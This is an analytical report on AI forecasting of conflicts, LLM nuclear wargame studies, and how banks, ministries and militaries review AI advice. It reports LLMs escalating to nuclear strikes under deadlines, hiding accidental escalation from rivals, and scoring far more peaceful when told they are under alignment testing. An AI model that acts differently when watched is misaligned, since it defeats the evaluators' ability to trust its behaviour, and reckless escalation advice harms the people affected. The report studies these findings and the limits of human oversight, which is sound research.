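On ordinary questions about world events, AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. An AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus, in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

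Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a ministry can't make up for weak models by averaging many of them.

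The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result. Several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company, which has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, while superforecasters can ignore an overreaction. The point still matters for stability, because a foreign ministry that used such a system would import the market's swings into its own judgments.

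Diplomats often need answers to harder, conditional questions, such as whether a rival will attack if they refuse its demand. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to think AI has improved but is still behind the top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister who needs to know what a concession would cause. Governments often make concessions when war already looks likely, so war may follow concessions more often than it follows firmness, even if every concession reduces the danger. To test whether AI can distinguish what a decision causes from what tends to follow it, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position and change one decision.

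### Why accuracy on wars is hard to measure

Success at forecasting ordinary events is weak evidence of skill at forecasting wars, because wars are rare. Suppose a tournament asks 1,000 questions about whether one country will attack another within a month, and two attacks occur. A forecaster who always answers 0.2 percent has an average squared error of 0.002, which looks nearly perfect. Another forecaster answers 50 percent before each of the two attacks and before two false alarms, and 0 percent otherwise. The second set of forecasts is far more useful to a foreign ministry, but its average error is only 0.001 lower.

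Researchers partly get around this by studying conflicts already under way. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests LLMs on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, asking them to predict whether deaths in the next 14 days will exceed 130 percent of a two-week baseline. This happened in 21 percent of cases, often enough to compare forecasters. But a program that always answered "no" would be right 79 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 80 percent would mean little. A model that does well at this task may also be much better at predicting escalation in existing conflicts than the outbreak of new ones.

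Models may also have better information about some regions than others. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) is about such gaps in their information on conflict zones. These gaps would matter most in places that few people write about, where a ministry has the fewest other sources.

### What foreign ministries have done with warnings

Germany's Federal Foreign Office has a system, PREVIEW, that uses public data on politics, economics and violence to identify countries at risk of crisis. Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden developed ViEWS, a public system that forecasts political violence month by month, up to three years ahead. Other ministries use AI mainly to handle text. The US State Department, for example, introduced a chatbot called StateChat in 2024 to help staff draft, translate and summarize documents.

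There is little public evidence on whether these forecasting systems have led governments to act earlier. Older cases, in which people made the forecasts, suggest that officials often fail to act even when a warning is accurate. In January 1994, Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and a plan to exterminate Tutsi. He wanted to seize the weapons, but headquarters refused. The genocide began in April. The same warning from a program would have gone to the same officials, who feared losing peacekeepers in another failed mission.

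In late 2021 the United States and Britain warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and shared an unusual amount of intelligence to persuade their allies. France and Germany remained doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, who then led the French armed forces, later told *Le Monde* that his analysts had thought an invasion would be too costly for Russia to choose. They were right about the cost, but Russia's leaders apparently expected a quick victory. To predict a war, analysts have to estimate what the other government believes about its odds, even if that belief is wrong. The warning gave Ukraine's supporters time to send weapons and prepare sanctions, but it did not lead to a deal.

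The United Nations Security Council acted early to keep the wars in neighboring parts of Yugoslavia from spreading to Macedonia, approving a peacekeeping force in December 1992 at the request of the country's president. The force stayed until 1999, and no war broke out there during that time. The peacekeepers were too few to threaten anyone, but a government that responds to a forecast by moving its own army is more likely to alarm its rival. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* also describes this danger.

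Nobody can prove that Macedonia would have had a war without the peacekeepers. Early-warning systems are hard to evaluate for the same reason, because a warning that leads to successful prevention looks like a false alarm. A ministry that judges a system only by how often its predictions come true may drop it because its warnings helped prevent the events it predicted.

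## Wargames with language models: do they escalate?

A ministry that asks an LLM what a rival will do next can also ask it how to respond. The answer affects how strongly the ministry reacts, and therefore the loop gain of the crisis. Researchers place LLMs in simulated crises to study how they respond, usually in the role of a country's leader rather than an adviser.

### The experiments of 2024

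Worries about machines in wargames are older than LLMs. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, mentions a 2021 study in which games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that all five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over a whole game, and their decisions to escalate followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with human feedback to give answers that people prefer, escalated the most.

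That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in a wargame of a crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that the LLMs were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones behave.

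### Twenty-one games between newer models

*AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports a larger experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modeled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

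On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Actions at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

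In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes on military targets. In 76 percent, escalation reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its already extreme actions worse.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions or withdrawals, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action they chose, returning all forces to their original positions, made up about 7 percent of decisions. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that an accident had been unintended.

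How far a crisis escalated depended on the pair of models. In one scenario, a test of alliances, Claude and Gemini reached a score of 850, which represents a threat to destroy cities. GPT-5.2 and Claude peaked at 575, and two copies of GPT-5.2 never went above 125 in 40 turns. The loop-gain model would predict this if GPT-5.2 reacted more weakly than the other two. But its restraint was a disadvantage, because GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline that it played against another model.

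The game's rules explain part of the escalation. Territory went to the more forceful side, so a concession would usually have lost territory. A threat against cities also counted for less than half its normal value until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a first tactical strike increased the value of later threats. The models saw how territory shifted after each turn and could have noticed that force won territory.

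### What happened when the games had deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The table's win counts exclude games between copies of the same model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
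| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average escalation score without a deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average escalation score with a deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |

With a deadline, Claude went from winning every game to winning a third, and GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75 percent. Only GPT-5.2 changed its behavior much. Claude acted about as forcefully as before and lost mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

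The paper reports that models in losing positions escalated sharply as a deadline approached. In one game, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win all the mining rights in a disputed area. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, and won by using a tactical nuclear weapon. In a game with a 20-turn limit, it went from a conventional offensive on turn 18 to multiple nuclear strikes on turn 19, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. Its rivals had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2. In a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 when it took GPT-5.2's earlier caution for weakness, and it then lost to a sudden nuclear threat.

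Some escalation came before the deadline. Half of the twelve games ended more than two turns early, and Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war on turn 4 of a game with a 15-turn limit. In that scenario, each side had been warned that the other was about to strike first, which could explain the attack even if the deadline played no part.

The whole comparison has the same problem, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one story, defeat would destroy the government and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But he mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

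The number of games is also small. If deadlines made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins were distributed at random among its twelve games, the chance that all six would come in games with deadlines is 3 percent. The chance of Claude's pattern is also 3 percent, but the two results are not independent because half of Claude's games were against GPT-5.2.

A player that would otherwise avoid escalating may have a reason to do so if it knows which turn is the last. Suppose a nuclear strike gains 3 points of territory at once, and the rival's retaliation takes back 1 point on every later turn. With ten turns still to come, the strike loses 7 points overall. On the last turn it gains 3, because the game ends before the rival can respond. Real deadlines seldom work this way, since a country that receives an ultimatum can still retaliate the day after it expires.

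These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time to think, so the result doesn't show what LLMs or leaders would do with only minutes to decide. Fast analysis can give governments more turns before a fixed deadline. If an ultimatum expires in 48 hours and each exchange of proposals takes 12 hours, the two sides have time for four exchanges. If software cuts each exchange to two hours, they have time for 24. Whether the extra exchanges help depends on the loop gain.

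### Single decisions look calmer

LLMs have been far more cautious in experiments that ask for one decision at a time. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave five models a choice of three responses to a crisis. Negotiating gained half a point of territory for certain, matching the rival's move had a 50 percent chance of gaining one point, and escalating had a 25 percent chance of gaining two. Each response gained half a point on average, so escalating had no scoring advantage. In three scenarios written in English, the models chose to escalate once in more than 700 decisions.

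The models were bolder when they were losing. In a border dispute, they matched the rival's move in about a third of decisions when they stood to gain and in three quarters when they stood to lose. Payne also tested a sports match with two minutes left. The models chose the riskiest tactic 86 percent of the time when their team was behind, but only 1 percent when the score was tied. Both versions had the same time left, so the difference came from being behind. This is consistent with GPT-5.2's late nuclear strikes, although this experiment used older models.

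The models escalated far more often in a French version of the border dispute than in the English one, though still in only about 5 percent of decisions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Eight LLMs were asked to recommend what to do in 151 situations written by experts, with the deciding country varied and each question repeated five times. In 76 of the situations, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers involved nuclear force, but nearly all of these were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers.

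The country the models advised affected their choices more than dramatic wording did. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option increased the rate significantly for only three of them, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Some of the differences between countries may reflect real policy. In a sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

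Many answers changed when the researchers asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

A model's behavior in a crisis is also a poor predictor of its answers on arms control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The answer format may explain some of these refusals. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some arms-control questions with a "None of the above" option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions.

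### The dispute over where escalation comes from

It is hard to explain by a general tendency toward war why LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games but chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of single answers. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the goals set in the games are responsible. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had LLMs lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The LLMs set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking them from a list.

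In the first version, both sides avoided war, although there were demonstrations of nuclear weapons. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. The table lists these games with the other results.

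| Experiment | How the LLMs chose | What they were trying to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence* | From 30 actions, over many turns | Win territory | Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | In their own words, over several turns | Pursue aims they set themselves | No war |
| League and Dawson, third version | In their own words, over several turns | Red had to settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |
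| Jensen and colleagues | From 5 actions, once | Recommend an action, with no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The third version shows that LLMs can start a nuclear war without a menu that suggests it. The answers LLMs gave Jensen and colleagues show that a menu with nuclear options doesn't by itself lead to nuclear use. Both results support League and Dawson's explanation, but the experiments differ in many other ways, and League and Dawson ran each of their versions only a few times. They propose a direct test with one model and one scenario, varying only the type of move and the source of the goals. It would need a few hundred runs.

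Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that LLMs learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats and resolve, and few authors write about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

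There is some evidence that LLMs repeat what is in their training text. In League and Dawson's games set in the Napoleonic era, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. But training text alone can't explain why telling Red to win changed the outcome, since that text stayed the same. It may explain which actions an LLM considers once it has to win, while the goal determines whether it needs them. GPT-4-Base's behavior in 2024 suggests that training on human feedback can restrain such tendencies. Payne suspects that this training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which it then crossed under the deadlines.

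The role of goals is not very reassuring for governments that take advice from AI. Ministries normally have objectives, and an official under pressure is more likely to ask how to win a dispute than to let the software choose its own aims.

LLMs may also answer differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When the question began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped.

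The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support; the average weight on civilian deaths barely rose. A model that is told it is in a safety test could therefore look more peaceful than it would be in a ministry. Chupilkin told the models the purpose of the test, so the result doesn't show how often models recognize a test on their own, or whether they treat wargames as mere games.

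### How far simple changes in use can reduce escalation

Wording can make LLMs calmer as well as more aggressive. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model that they expected to escalate easily. They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent.

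They then left the temperature at 1 and changed the instructions. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 percent. Asking the model to write down how it could pursue its goals without provoking others lowered it by 28 percent, and asking it to write about ways to de-escalate lowered it by 57 percent. With this last instruction, nuclear attacks disappeared from the simulations. The countries still became more hostile over the 14 days, but ended at a score of 6.5 instead of 11.1.

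Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. But their results come from a single small model, and the experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. That omission matters because a restrained model can lose, as GPT-5.2 did in games without deadlines. A government that finds its adviser too soft can restore the original instructions or ask for more aggressive advice.

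Repeating a question is another easy safeguard. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers. If three offices each ask once, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one receives that advice. If one office asks five times and takes the majority answer, the chance falls to about 6 percent. This works because the differences between runs are random, but it doesn't correct a bias that appears in every answer.

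### Human players and what the games can show

These results need a human baseline, because people escalate in wargames too. *The Coming Storm*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes games about a conflict close to becoming a regional war. Most participants felt drawn to escalate even though they expected little advantage from it. Jensen and colleagues didn't put their questions to people, so nobody knows whether experts would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the LLMs did.

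In early 2023, CSIS also tested how a rival's use of AI affects human decisions. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, describes two games in which 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, led a nuclear-armed country defending an ally, without an AI adviser. Both groups received the same briefing, except that only one learned how much the rival used AI. The rival's scripted actions grew more aggressive in each of three rounds.

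The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall approach to the crisis or in how they rated the risk of nuclear war. But in the first round, 60 percent of the responses from players who didn't know about the rival's AI were of medium strength, compared with 36 percent in the other group, which more often sent mild signals. The players who didn't know about the AI wanted to test what the rival could do. After the rival launched widespread conventional attacks, they also responded with significantly stronger conventional strikes than the other group. Uncertainty about another country's software may therefore strengthen reactions even if the software is harmless.

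With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect on nuclear risk. The rival escalated whatever the players did, so the games could measure how people react but not whether a crisis would have died out.

In the tournament between LLMs, each model's choice took effect at once, whereas a leader can reject a recommendation, soften it or consult an ally first. Panda and Reddie argue that games between LLMs provide data about LLMs and very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson agree, but they expect teams of people and AI to make more of these decisions, which makes the behavior of LLMs worth studying in its own right. A ministry can use the games to find out before a crisis whether a system's advice changes with the language, the country, the stated goal or a deadline.

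Some findings are less alarming than the tournament's. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defense institute, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or further bargaining. LLMs can also play the opponent against human players. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which military attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team in an Arctic crisis. The game tested whether the AI could imitate a state credibly and did not assess the attachés' decisions.

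A more direct test of stability would measure how strongly an LLM reacts to a rival's moves. Researchers could show an LLM the same crisis many times, make the rival's last move slightly stronger in half of the runs, and record how much stronger the recommended response becomes. Running this test on the LLMs on both sides would give an estimate of the loop gain, assuming officials followed every recommendation. Repeating it with experienced officials, some with an LLM adviser and some without, would show how much the advice affects their decisions.

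## How people pass on, check or delay AI advice

Unlike the models in those wargames, a bank, ministry or military headquarters usually acts on AI advice only after officials have read and approved it. This review often takes longer than the AI's analysis.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a bank's software flags a large borrower as being in trouble and recommends cutting its credit. A credit analyst reads the recommendation first. In five minutes she can check that it concerns the right company and fits what she already knows. In an hour she can compare its figures with the borrower's accounts, but rebuilding the forecast from independent data would take her days. She passes the recommendation to a risk manager, who consults the lawyers and the client's account manager, and then a credit committee decides.

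If the analysis takes *A* hours and everything after it takes *R* hours, the decision takes *A* + *R* hours. Software that cuts *A* from ten hours to one saves nine hours, but how much that matters depends on *R*.

| Time for checking and approval | Total with a ten-hour analysis | Total with a one-hour analysis | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 hours 5 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes | 89% |
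| 2 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours | 75% |
| 1 day | 34 hours | 25 hours | 26% |
| 3 days | 82 hours | 73 hours | 11% |

With three days of approval, even an instant analysis would save only 12 percent. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

Faster analysis speeds up a crisis much more when approval is quick. Suppose two governments react to each other with a loop gain of 1.21, so that a disturbance grows by 21% each round and tenfold in about twelve rounds. If approval takes three days on each side, faster analysis shortens those twelve rounds from about 82 days to 73. If approval takes five minutes, it shortens them from ten days to 26 hours.

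Many committees also meet on fixed days. If the credit committee meets once a week, an analysis that is ready nine hours sooner usually goes to the same meeting it would have gone to anyway. In about 5 percent of cases, a meeting falls within those nine hours, and the decision comes a week earlier.

Having officials review an analysis at the same time can save more time than better software. If three officials each need a day and work one after another, approval takes three days. If they all read the analysis at once, approval takes one day, and the whole decision takes 34 hours even if the analysis still takes ten. However, none of them sees the others' objections before answering.

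Faster analysis can delay decisions by giving people more to read. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten cases a day on average, and that both the arrival of cases and the time each one takes are random. If *a* cases arrive per day, the average time from arrival to completed review is 1/(10 − *a*) days under standard queueing theory. That is 0.2 days for five cases a day, 1 day for nine, and 2 days for nine and a half. Above ten, the queue keeps growing. If faster software leads a department to submit nine and a half cases a day instead of five, each case waits an average of 1.8 working days longer for a completed review, which is more than the nine hours the software saved.

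The reviewer can clear the queue by spending less time on each case, but will then miss more errors. Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of these when spending ten minutes on each case but only 20 percent when spending one minute. In 10,000 minutes, the reviewer can check 1,000 recommendations and let 10 wrong ones through, or check 10,000 and let 400 through, which is forty times as many mistakes for ten times as many decisions.

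### Targeting with a hundredth of the staff

Military targeting is the best-known case of software removing a bottleneck. The Maven Smart System combines images, sensor reports, unit positions and other data to help US staffs find and choose targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020 and that the test did not go especially well. By 2022, a team of 20 using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

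That figure measures labor, not speed or accuracy. It also compares a demonstration with a war fought 19 years earlier, so better communications and other equipment may explain part of the reduction. But a hundredfold reduction in staff is too large to dismiss, and the military has adopted the system widely. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 there were licenses at every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace.

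The smaller team also has fewer people who might notice a mistake. If the total number of targets stays the same, each member is responsible for a hundred times as many. Large staffs can also make mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the mistaken NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Both happened despite elaborate review procedures.

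Faster targeting shifts delays to other parts of the army. Artillery units that fire sooner and more often will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose decision-support software for resupply and for the daily air plan, but nobody has yet built either system as they describe it. The main difficulty, in their view, is the data rather than the programming. Individual units often keep the necessary data in slides and spreadsheets in their own formats, so somebody has to make the data available before any software can help.

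### What is known about the 2026 Iran campaign

US forces used AI tools in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, wrote on March 11 that such tools could cut processes that had taken hours or even days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite media reports that Maven was key to the rapid targeting, and say that Central Command's own statements suggest the same.

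Cooper's two claims are compatible, but they leave out how much checking the people did. Judging that would require knowing how long officers spent on each recommendation, how many they rejected, and how often the recommendations were wrong. A deadly strike on an Iranian school drew attention to these questions, but the strike alone can't show whether the software, the underlying data or the people who approved it were at fault.

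*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) focuses on the time left for review. Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is taking a larger role in identifying and recommending targets while people have less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

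In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that Israeli intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target that the Lavender system had marked in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour, compared with six at ten minutes each, and both count as human approval.

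### Fighting faster and deciding to fight

Cooper was describing choices within a war already under way. Deciding to start a war involves different people and usually takes far longer. The US Congress authorized force against Iraq in October 2002, and the invasion began in March 2003. In those five months, governments argued about weapons inspections, a United Nations resolution and which countries would take part, and replacing 2,000 targeting staff with 20 would hardly have shortened those arguments.

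Faster targeting can still affect the political decision, making war more likely even if neither government decides any faster. In the earlier bargaining example, each side expected to lose 10 points by going to war, so the two governments could disagree by up to 20 percentage points about the odds and still find a deal. If faster targeting lowers one side's expected loss to 5 points, that limit falls to 15.

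A faster pace of strikes makes slow diplomacy more harmful once fighting has started. Suppose two governments need two days to agree on a ceasefire. In that time, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit 200, and one that strikes 1,000 a day will hit 2,000. Each strike may give the other side a new reason to refuse.

But faster planning can also let leaders wait. If armed forces need three days to prepare a response, a president who wants one ready by Friday has to give the order on Tuesday. If they need one day, she can wait until Thursday, and two more days of talks may make the order unnecessary. This only works if she does wait, and if the rival doesn't see her ability to strike at short notice as a reason to act first.

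### How much British financial firms delegate

The best figures on who acts on AI advice come from finance. On October 26, the Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them answered all the questions, including those on AI agents. A firm could report several levels of autonomy.

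| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two percent of 105 firms is about two firms. The most common agents help with office work and programming. No more than 9 percent of firms used agents, or expected to within the next year, for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself.

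These figures count firms, not decisions or money. A small insurer counts as much as a global bank, although one large bank with autonomous agents could affect the market more than fifty small firms without them. Older trading algorithms, including the kind involved in the 2010 flash crash, have placed orders without individual approval for decades, so the low figures for agents do not mean that people approve most trades.

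The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, assessed AI agents again in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee considers their use in systemically important functions still limited. The committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority, and it warned that deposits and investments could move too quickly for institutions to respond even if every agent works as intended.

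The Bank of England had reached a similar view in the spring. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could rise rapidly. The summary of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, puts more weight on control, saying that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them.

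The committee's judgment is reassuring about agents that act by themselves, but less so about agents that only advise people. If officials at many banks receive similar warnings and approve similar sales, prices fall much as they would if the software had placed the orders, but later. The 80 percent of firms that use agents to support decisions could contribute to such a fall without giving any agent more autonomy.

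### Whether reviewers can see inside the system

A bank's staff can do little to check a forecast if they don't know how the system produced it. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from the October survey that 53 percent of the systems firms consider most important to their business came from outside suppliers, up from 35 percent in 2024. Only 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of such third-party systems, compared with 77 percent for those they had built. For the outside systems, 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

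A contract can determine who pays for an error, but it doesn't help an analyst spot one. She can test the output against other evidence, as Petrov did with the Soviet satellite warning. That takes time, and the evidence has to come from a source other than the supplier.

Firms also review AI before allowing its use. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), which covers the Bank's meetings with regulated firms, says that cautious risk departments and traditional model testing were slowing AI projects. This delay occurs once per system instead of once per decision. The review can catch a fault before it affects thousands of cases, but it offers little protection if the system later changes or meets a situation the testers didn't foresee. DIGIT reports that 94 percent of firms had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

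According to Seers (2026), the Bank of England's Breeden told central bankers in June that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person to approve every action an agent takes. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a worry among members of its advisory group on AI that agents may speed up decisions so much that staff don't have time to refer a problem to someone more senior. Supervisors face the same difficulty with less experience of the technology. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 40 percent of industry respondents but only 20 percent of regulators described their AI adoption as advanced.

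### When people trust the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when available evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. Both groups could see the gauges, but the students with an aid checked them less carefully.

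Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be, and measured participants' knowledge and experience of AI.

People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. An institution may therefore be at particular risk when its staff have learned enough to use a system but not enough to recognize its failures. The study compared people with different backgrounds, so it can't prove that more training would correct the bias. The participants were also members of the public, who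 had less to lose from a mistake than an air defense officer would.

Better AI can lead people to check its advice less carefully. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and gave some of them AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed the recommendations more readily and assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI.

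A more accurate AI system can lead to more wrong decisions if its reviewer becomes less careful. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and an attentive reviewer catches half of its errors, so 5 percent of final decisions are wrong. If a better system is wrong in only 6 percent of cases, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only a tenth of the errors, the figure rises to 5.4 percent. The better system also affects stability more than these averages show, because nine in ten of its errors reach the market or the rival government.

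Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake weapon images to the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A bank or headquarters could likewise insert known errors into its AI recommendations during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. The rejection rate in normal work is harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean good software or careless review.

### When people distrust it, or ask for more

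People can also give good advice too little weight. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. A ministry whose warning system has raised one false alarm may therefore ignore a later warning that is correct.

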